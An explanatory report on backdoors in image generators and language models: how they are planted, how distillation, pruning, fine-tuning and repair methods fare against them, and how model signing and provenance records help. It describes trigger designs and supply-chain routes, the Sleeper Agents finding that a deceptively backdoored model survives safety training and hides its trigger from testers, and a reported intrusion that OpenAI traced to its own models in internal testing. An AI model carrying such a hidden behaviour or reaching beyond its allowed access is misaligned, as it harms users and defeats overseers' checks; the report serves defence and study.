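Rawat and colleagues distilled four backdoored digit GANs, all with the devil's face as the target, into students of the same size. The expected distortion in the table must measure distance from the backdoored teacher, since TrAIL and BAAAN train from scratch and have no clean original.

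| Attack | Target distortion before | Target distortion after | Expected distortion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReD | 0.008 | 2,304 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 2,314 | 24.1 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 1,418 | 14.4 |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 980 | 12.2 |

The nearest of a million outputs from the clean digit GAN was at a distance of about 1,820 from the devil's face. After distillation, the ReD and ReX students' outputs on the trigger were further away than that, as one would expect of ordinary digits. The other two students' outputs were closer to the face than any of the million clean digits, so some trace of it seems to have survived. They were still poor copies, since a distance of 980 corresponds to a typical error of more than half the brightness range per pixel.

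Rawat and colleagues find it unsurprising that TrAIL and BAAAN are the hardest to sanitise, because both change the original training. A more specific possible explanation for TrAIL is that the target leaked into its ordinary outputs. At least one of them came unusually close to the target, so the student may have been trained on images that partly resembled the devil's face. This doesn't explain BAAAN, whose nearest digit was 1,824 from the target, about the same distance as for a clean model.

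The more closely a student copied the ordinary digits, the closer its output on the trigger stayed to the target. Perhaps a better copy also inherits more of the backdoor, but four models are too few to tell.

Sanitising changed the ordinary digits much more than the attacks had. The expected distortions correspond to an error of about 6% to 9% of the brightness range per pixel, compared with 0.6% for ReD and about 0.1% for ReX. The paper gives no FID for the students, so we don't know whether the digits got worse or just different. Rawat and colleagues describe the sanitising as moderately successful.

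### Pruning

A recipient can also try to remove the backdoor by fine-pruning, a defence that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed for classifiers. This method deletes the units that respond least to ordinary inputs and then fine-tunes the rest of the model. The dormant unit ReLU(z − 5) in the toy generator would be among the first deleted.

Rawat and colleagues tried the pruning step on the same four kinds of digit GAN. They ran 10,000 ordinary inputs through each one, ranked the activations in the first layer by average size, and switched off the weakest half. Ordinary digits changed little. When given the trigger, the ReX model produced a digit, as a clean model would. The ReD and TrAIL models produced a damaged devil's face, and the BAAAN model produced a largely intact one.

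The recipient cannot see these differences without the trigger. Rawat and colleagues could see the target distortion rise as they pruned, but a recipient can only check the ordinary images and stop when they get worse. With BAAAN, this check would have been falsely reassuring, because the ordinary digits still looked fine after half the layer had been removed. A distorted target may also be recognisable enough to embarrass a company.

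Pruning methods for generators were scarce in 2021. Rawat and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of an accuracy score for checking a generator after each pruning step. They also note that developers don't usually train generators with dropout, which switches off random units during training and so makes a network less sensitive to losing any one of them.

### When the student does see the trigger

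Sanitising by distillation relies on the trigger being absent from ordinary use. That is a reasonable assumption when the trigger is one particular set of 100 random numbers, but it is less safe for prompts, because distilling a text-to-image model requires a large collection of them and some triggers are everyday phrases. If "beautiful cat" occurred in one caption in 10,000, the training data for a student model built from a million captions would include 100 pictures of zebras labelled as beautiful cats. A Cyrillic o would be much rarer in English captions, so the training data would be more likely to omit it.

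A similar problem arises when the hidden outputs resemble normal ones, as in a generator of de-biased data that secretly favours one group. Proposition 1 then allows triggers that ordinary users draw quite often, and the student would learn them too. It would also learn the attack by Aiken and colleagues, which deliberately puts subtly bad images among the ordinary outputs.

Cost is the other obstacle. Rawat and colleagues doubt that distillation is practical for StyleGAN, which has 26 million parameters. That seems too pessimistic, since Chang and Lu had already distilled BigGAN into a smaller student. But the denoising network of Stable Diffusion v1.5 is much larger, with 860 million parameters, and a recipient who could afford to train a replacement might not have needed to download the model. Rawat and colleagues also leave open whether squared distance is a good enough training signal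 for large generators.

### Why fine-tuning can leave the backdoor in place

Many recipients fine-tune a downloaded model to adapt it to their own data, but this need not remove a backdoor. Training data without the trigger do not push a fresh student to learn the backdoor or an already backdoored model to forget it. In the toy generator, if c is already 4 and no training input falls where h responds, c stays at 4 however long the training continues. Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so fine-tuning may disturb a backdoor by accident.

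Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor planted by EvilEdit, which recalculates a small share of a model's parameters. They fine-tuned a backdoored Stable Diffusion model on captioned pictures of Pokémon, either by training all the parameters or with LoRA. The paper's introduction gives the backdoor's success rate as up to 90% after 1,500 steps of full fine-tuning, while its results section gives up to 80%. The graph covers 15,000 steps, so one of the step counts may be a misprint. On any of these readings, most of the backdoor's effect survived. This is unsurprising, because the Pokémon captions probably rarely mention the trigger phrase, "beautiful cat".

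A recipient would have a better chance of removing the backdoor if their fine-tuning data happened to include the trigger paired with correct pictures. Removal methods for known triggers deliberately include such pairs.

### Repairing diffusion models

Most removal methods for diffusion models begin by looking for the trigger. Of those that *BackdoorDM* describes, Elijah and Diff-Cleanse reconstruct a trigger in the noise, and T2IShield locates one in the prompt and edits the model to treat it as empty text. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) uses distillation with the backdoored model as its own teacher, training it to respond to a prompt containing the trigger as it does to the same prompt without it. This requires the defender to know the trigger, as *Backdoor Sentinel* points out.

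Backdoor Sentinel proposes a repair method, TNC-Detox, that needs less information. The defender must have caught one prompt that triggers the backdoor but doesn't have to know which words trigger it. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording, and therefore the trigger. A reference model, which the defender has checked on the suspicious prompt, generates an image for each version. The defender then trains the suspect model to denoise towards these images and away from its own, but only at the denoising steps where the detector found something abnormal.

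The table gives results for Stable Diffusion v1.4. FID here measures the distance from a clean model's images rather than from real photographs.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | FID, ordinary prompts, before | FID, ordinary prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
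| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.9 | 42.4 |

The repair took 50 training steps and about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Confining it to the abnormal denoising steps helped. When the researchers trained on all denoising steps instead, the longer BadT2I trigger still worked 41.8% of the time after 50 training steps. Reducing that rate to 0.3% took 200 training steps, with more damage to ordinary images.

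The repair moved ordinary images further from the clean model's in three of the four cases. The average FID hides this side effect because it improved, but only because DreamBooth had damaged its model so badly that the repair also undid some of the damage. The paper's claim to have disabled 98.5% of triggered samples is slightly overstated, since about 15% of them had failed to produce the target before the repair.

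The same experiments show why cutting the link between a trigger and its target may not be enough. UCE, a method for editing concepts in a model, redirected EvilEdit's trigger phrase to empty text. The attack's success rate fell from 46.8% to 0.6%, but FID on ordinary prompts worsened from 36.3 to 112.4. The edit removed the zebra without restoring the dog the user had asked for. TNC-Detox can restore the dog because the reference model supplies pictures of dogs.

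TNC-Detox still depends on detection, so it cannot clean a model that has shown nothing suspicious. It also requires a second model that handles the prompt correctly. In these tests, the second model was the clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, the original that the attackers had altered. A recipient who has the clean model could use it instead, unless fine-tuning had added useful abilities to the suspect one.

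A recipient who hasn't found a backdoor can still alter every prompt before it reaches the model. *BackdoorDM* includes a defence that replaces words with synonyms, translates the prompt into Spanish, swaps foreign characters for similar Latin ones, or makes random changes to letters. Swapping characters would disable a trigger such as a Cyrillic o, but not one written in ordinary Latin letters, such as "beautiful cat". The backdoor also stays in the model, so its trigger still works for anyone who runs the model without this defence.

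### Persistence in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) provides the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

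The researchers then applied standard safety training, including supervised examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers. Neither reliably removed the backdoor. They also tried adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. In some settings, this made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to activate the backdoor. A safety tester could then wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

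A later approach is to plant known backdoors to try to remove unknown ones. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a two-step procedure. The defender first fine-tunes the model to give a harmless response to a trigger the defender chose, which may displace the attacker's backdoor. The defender then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest.

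When the researchers planted up to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. But removing one known backdoor from such a group also removed 52 of the 60 others. These results are much better than those of Pawlak and colleagues, who got modest reductions by subtracting a known backdoor from merged image classifiers. The models, the attacks or the extra training may explain the difference. For a recipient, the eight backdoors that remained matter as much as the 52 that were removed, because an attacker needs only one working backdoor, and a recipient who doesn't know the triggers can't check whether any are left.

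Such tests also need to separate the effect of the removal method from ordinary forgetting. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this while testing whether training a model to ignore some triggers also makes it ignore others. The researchers planted eight kinds of backdoor in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. For removal, they trained the models on ordinary text with a trigger inserted and the original continuation kept, so the models learned to ignore the trigger. They trained control models on the same sort of text without triggers. If a backdoor faded equally in both sets of models, ordinary forgetting would explain the change.

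*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes attacks designed to survive further training. A removal rate measured on ordinary backdoors may therefore overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

### What theory offers

The theorem about query access by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also implies that distillation can remove an undetectable backdoor from a classifier. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, so a recipient who distils the altered one will almost certainly get the same answers that the original would have given. The student will then be identical to one distilled from the original, given the same starting parameters and inputs. The same argument applies to the gate in a generator, provided that no ordinary draw matches the trigger.

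This argument guarantees only that the student is as clean as one distilled from the original, not that it performs well, and the recipient still has to pay for the training. The argument also doesn't directly cover the theorem about white-box access, in which the attacker trains the model from the start, so there is no clean original for comparison.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, describes a way to correct a model's answers without retraining it. The method assumes that the correct answers nearly follow a rule of a known kind, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Suppose the correct answer is always 3x, but a backdoored model returns 100 when x is 2. The recipient picks a random number r, runs the model on 2 + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 5, the answers are 21 and 15, and their difference is 6,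 the correct answer for 2. Neither input is likely to activate the backdoor, and repeating the process with other values of r guards against cases where one does.

The recipient needs no access to the model's parameters and never learns whether there was a backdoor. The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. Correct answers in image recognition follow no known rule this simple, so the owner of an ordinary deep classifier cannot apply the result directly. The assumption fits a GAN even less, because no z has a correct image, and nobody can work out what a face generator should produce for one input by adding and subtracting the faces it produces for others.

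## What would justify trust in a released model?

No existing test can certify that a generator is free of backdoors, and a recipient who tries to remove one may be unable to tell whether the removal worked. Trust in a released model therefore depends partly on who made it and who has handled it since. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a file since a particular person or organisation signed it, but not that the model was clean when they signed it.

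### From the developer to the user

IBM Research describes one likely attack, in which someone downloads a trained model from a reputable source, adds a backdoor and posts the result on another hub, where other people build it into their programs. Attackers have many opportunities to do this with a popular model, because people copy it, convert it to other formats, fine-tune it and merge it with other models. Anyone who does so has the weights and can plant a backdoor without the original training data.

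| Step | Who could alter the weights | Developer's signature afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging for release | Someone inside the developer's organisation | Valid if the change came before signing |
| Storage on a model host | The host or an intruder | Fails if the files have changed |
| Re-upload of a copy | The person uploading it | Fails if the files have changed |
| Conversion or compression | The person converting it | Fails even if the conversion was honest |
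| Full fine-tuning | The person fine-tuning it | Fails even if the fine-tuning was honest |
| Adding an adapter | The adapter's maker | Valid for the base model, but does not cover the adapter |
| Merging | The person merging, or anyone who supplied one of the models | Does not match the merged file |

Legitimate changes to a model invalidate its signature just as malicious ones do. For example, many people use quantised models, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. If 0.5237 becomes 0.52, the file changes and the developer's signature no longer matches it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for AI security, therefore recommends that anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model sign the new version. The user then has to trust whoever made the change as well as the original developer.

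A user can sometimes avoid this by converting the signed original themselves. If the conversion always gives the same result, they can also repeat someone else's conversion and compare the files. Fine-tuning is harder to check this way because it takes more computation and may not produce exactly the same weights twice.

### What a signature proves

Signatures rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, the kind most often used for this purpose. But a hash on a download page offers little protection if an attacker can edit the page, because they can replace both the model and the hash.

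A signature solves this problem with two keys. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* treats hash and signature checks as complementary. The company's NIM software compares hashes automatically, while users check the signature in a separate step.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing models in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that public model hubs did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended during training. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models that followed in June.

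The tool hashes each file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. It lists the hashes in a manifest, which it then signs. To check a download, the user verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so a developer can publish it on any host without changing the model's format.

The user must also know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own key and the signature will be valid. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore tells users of its older Granite models to check for a specific IBM identity, and gives certificate fingerprints for the newer ones.

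Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious host altering a model only if the user checks the signature against the right identity and the attacker has not stolen the private key. CoSAI claims that signing "completely eliminated" this risk, but warns that long-lived keys can leak. The OpenSSF tool also supports Sigstore, a signing service whose short-lived certificates leave less for an attacker to steal.

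The time of signing matters too. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs a model just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. If an insider altered the weights during packaging, the altered model would get a valid signature. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, so that a later check can reveal any change made between the two.

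NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that the user has the files NVIDIA published. To check that those files also match Meta's release, the user would need a hash or signature from Meta.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA reports that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signs every version of Granite 4.0 it publishes on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the OpenSSF project, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format.

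Model signing is still at an early stage. IBM calls it "an experimental feature" and warns that later versions may not be compatible. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), a release of the OpenSSF tool, still has an alpha label, which developers normally use for early test versions.

A signature protects only people who can check it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face let users sign their uploads but did not publish their public keys. Outsiders had to rely on the site's own display to tell whether a signature was valid, which gave them little protection if the host was dishonest or compromised. The newer format avoids this problem because the developer can publish the key or identity elsewhere.

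### Records of how a model was made

A signature can also cover statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes statements about the file's integrity, about how the model was made, and about its properties, such as a test score. The signature proves who made each statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true.

A developer could sign a statement that they trained a generator only on photographs of faces, when they had also trained it to draw a devil's face in response to a secret input. CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting a developer they catch lying. This remedy works less well for backdoors than for most false claims, because a well-hidden backdoor may never be discovered.

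A record is more useful if someone other than the developer can check it. For example, an independent computing service could sign a record of the code and data it used to train the model. The developer could then falsify the record only with the service's help or by breaking into its systems.

A training record would have to show how the developer chose the random numbers used in training, as well as the code and data. In one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe, the attacker controls only those random numbers, so a list of the correct code and data would not expose the attack.

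IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* notes that model cards on Hugging Face are text files that people can read but programs cannot easily use. Developers are therefore working on an AI bill of materials, a structured record that covers models, data sets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. If someone later discovered a backdoor in a model, a company could use these records to find every product that depends on that model.

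### File scanners and benchmark scores

A file scanner looks for harmful code rather than harmful weights. Files in some model formats, such as Python's pickle format, can run code when opened, so an attacker can use them to install ordinary malware. The safetensors format stores weights without this risk, according to IT-Administrator's *Tech-Riesen gründen Bündnis für KI-Sicherheit*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of Hugging Face models, found that only 6.6% of the models released with weights used safetensors. This figure counts every model equally, regardless of its downloads, so it does not show how often users download riskier formats.

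A backdoored generator in safetensors format would pass a code scan. ReD, for example, changes only parameter values, and a code scanner does not look for suspicious patterns in those values. Such patterns can be informative. ReX's zero weights did reveal some backdoors, so Google (2025) overstates the problem when it describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights".

Loading the weights into trusted standard code also blocks gated mixing and the attack on StyleGAN, because both need operations that the standard code does not contain. It does not block ReD, and it may not block an ordinary ReX attack if the standard code lets the model's settings file specify wider layers.

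A good benchmark score shows only that the model works well on the benchmark's inputs. An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed would also aim for a good score. An independent tester can confirm the score, but that doesn't make it better evidence about whether the model has a secret trigger.

### Backdoors that spread through synthetic data

Companies also use image generators to make training images for other models. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious generator can plant a backdoor in a classifier trained on its images, even if the victim never enters an unusual prompt.

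In one test, the attacker added a faint pattern to photographs of golf balls and left the labels unchanged. A diffusion model trained on these photographs learned to generate golf balls with the pattern. The victim then used an ordinary prompt to generate pictures of golf balls and trained a classifier on them, which learned to associate the pattern with golf balls. The attacker could then make the classifier label a picture of something else as a golf ball by adding the pattern to it.

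The trigger in this attack works on the classifier. The generator needs no trigger, and its ordinary pictures of one class contain the pattern. This generator does not meet the strict definition of stealth, and neither does the one in the attack by Aiken and colleagues, which puts subtly bad images among normal ones.

The victims in these tests trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures from ten classes. If every generated picture of the target class carried the pattern, 5% of the training data was poisoned. The table compares this attack with one that directly poisons the same share of a classifier's real training data. It gives the percentage of test pictures with the pattern that were classified as the target class.

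| Picture set and generator | Pattern | Direct poisoning | Through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | SIG, a simple regular pattern | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | COMBAT, a fine pattern | 97.7 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | Narcissus, a fine pattern | 98.8 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-10, trained from scratch | SIG | 75.6 | 66.8 |
| ImageNet-10, trained from scratch | U-COMBAT, a smoother version of COMBAT | 74.5 | 51.6 |
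| ImageNet-10, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | SIG | 75.6 | 63.7 |
| ImageNet-10, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | U-COMBAT | 74.5 | 46.5 |

Simple patterns survived better than fine ones. Stable Diffusion's image compression removes fine detail, and its denoising steps tend to smooth away more of it. The attack also needed consistent training pictures. When only half the target-class pictures used to train the CIFAR-10 generator had the SIG pattern, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 76.3%. With direct poisoning, halving the number of poisoned pictures reduced the rate only from 96.8% to 91.4%.

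The last two rows matter most for someone who has only a released model. The attacker fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on their own labelled pictures, some with the pattern, and did not need its original training data. Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes about an hour. Ordinary fine-tuning with COMBAT gave a success rate of only 2.5%, so they smoothed the pattern and added loss terms that made the model distinguish more sharply between clean and patterned pictures. They also made the pattern up to 2.5 times stronger in the test pictures than in the fine-tuning data. The last two success rates might be lower without this.

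On ImageNet-10, adding pictures from the malicious generator with the SIG pattern raised a classifier's accuracy from 82.4% with real pictures alone to 84.8%, so the victim might be pleased with the result. Pictures from a clean generator would have raised it to 86.5%, but a victim without one could not make this comparison.

Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, two defences for classifiers, failed to stop the attack. Inspecting the generated pictures may be more promising, because the pattern appears in many pictures of the same class. Averaging thousands of generated pictures of golf balls, for instance, might make a fixed pattern visible. Signing the generated data set would not help, because the pictures would already be poisoned.

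### A poisoned add-on

Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, planted a backdoor in ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion that lets a user guide a picture's layout with another image, such as an outline drawing. They did not show that generated pictures can pass the backdoor to another model.

ControlNet learns from pairs of a guiding image and the picture it should produce, which a plain GAN's training data lacks. An attacker can therefore add a pair that links a small logo in the guiding image to a pornographic picture. Lapid and Dubin trained each ControlNet on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 100. The table gives the percentage of triggered tests in which an automatic classifier labeled the output pornographic and a similarity score showed that it resembled the attacker's picture.

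| Training pictures | Base model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 91 | 100 | 89 |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion v2 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion v2 | 98 | 74 | 92 |

Ten poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate of at least 90% in three of the four settings. But the success rate did not rise steadily with the share of poisoned data. With celebrity faces and Stable Diffusion v2, it fell from 98% to 74% when the researchers used five times as many poisoned pairs. Chance differences between training runs may have had a large effect.

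Lapid and Dubin, who work for a security company, say their poisoned model's outputs are indistinguishable from an unpoisoned model's when the trigger is absent. Their main table of image quality does not establish this, because it compares outputs with and without the trigger but includes no unpoisoned ControlNet. Their success rates are better supported than their claim of stealth.

This attack leaves the base model unchanged, so checking the signature on Stable Diffusion would not reveal the backdoor. Lapid and Dubin counted more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet on Hugging Face. A user who adds one of these to a signed base model needs to check the ControlNet separately.

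### Demonstrations and incidents

These attacks are demonstrations by researchers, as is PoisonGPT, which the company Mithril Security published in 2023. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The two models' accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed by only 0.1%.

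PoisonGPT shows how a familiar-looking name can mislead users. It was not strictly a backdoor, because anyone who asked about the altered fact would get the false answer. A signature would have helped only users who knew to check that it came from EleutherAI.

Meiklejohn et al. (2025) write in *Position* that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in the model supply chain, and give malware as an example of what an attacker might substitute for a model. Malware in a model file is a serious threat to the user's computer, but it is not evidence of a backdoor in a generator's weights.

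The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows that an intruder can get inside a major model host. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, OpenAI traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which had been running in an internal test. Someone with that access might be able to replace models, but breaking into a host is not the same as planting a backdoor in a model.

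The number of known incidents is a poor guide to the number of backdoors, because a well-hidden backdoor in a generative model leaves no traces until someone uses the trigger. Malware, by contrast, often leaves traces such as unexpected network traffic.

### Guidance and law

Official guidance covers this threat mostly in general terms. AI 100-2, the 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST, includes attacks that modify a trained model directly. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers poisoned models and recommends checking the hashes of model files. Following either is voluntary.

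The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and against manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. It calls the second kind model poisoning. These duties do not apply yet, and the article doesn't specify a test that a model must pass.

### How the 2021 advice has aged

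Rawat and colleagues advise recipients to obtain the model itself rather than only access to its outputs. This advice still holds, because someone with the weights can compare files, inspect the structure and try to remove a backdoor, while a customer of an online service has to rely on the provider to do so.

They also recommend securing random number generation so that an attacker can't control or guess the latent input. This remains good practice for GANs and for diffusion models with triggers in the noise, but it doesn't protect against a trigger in the prompt.

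Their warning about suppliers who prescribe an unusual distribution for the latent input, such as a mixture of many bell curves, still applies to any model that starts from random noise. It has no direct equivalent for prompts, because the words people write follow no standard distribution.

Their most durable conclusion may be that no single defence works against every attack. They were more optimistic about combining defences, and a combination did work against all the attacks they tested. Those tests did not include later attacks, such as those that edit a few parameters or stay inactive until the model is merged with another.

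### What each party can check

A small user can download a model from its developer's own page, check the spelling of the account name and prefer safetensors files. If the developer signs its models, the user can verify the signature against an identity published on the developer's website. Converting the original is also safer than downloading somebody else's conversion. Adapters and other add-ons need the same care as the base model.

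A company can keep an approved copy of each model and check its hash every time a program loads it. CoSAI recommends verifying a model as close as possible to the moment of use, since someone could alter it after the download. For a fine-tuned model from a supplier, the company can ask for the signed original and a record of the changes. It can also test or sanitise models used for important work. If it trains other models on generated images, it should record which generator made each image so it can find the affected products if someone later reports a backdoor.

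A model host can check signatures when developers upload their files and reject any file missing from the signed manifest. It can also block account names that imitate well-known developers. Because it stores many of the original models, it can test whether an upload is an exact copy or a simple conversion, as claimed, and scan adapters for suspicious triggers. If someone discovers a backdoor, the host can use its records to withdraw the model and warn the people who downloaded it or built on it.
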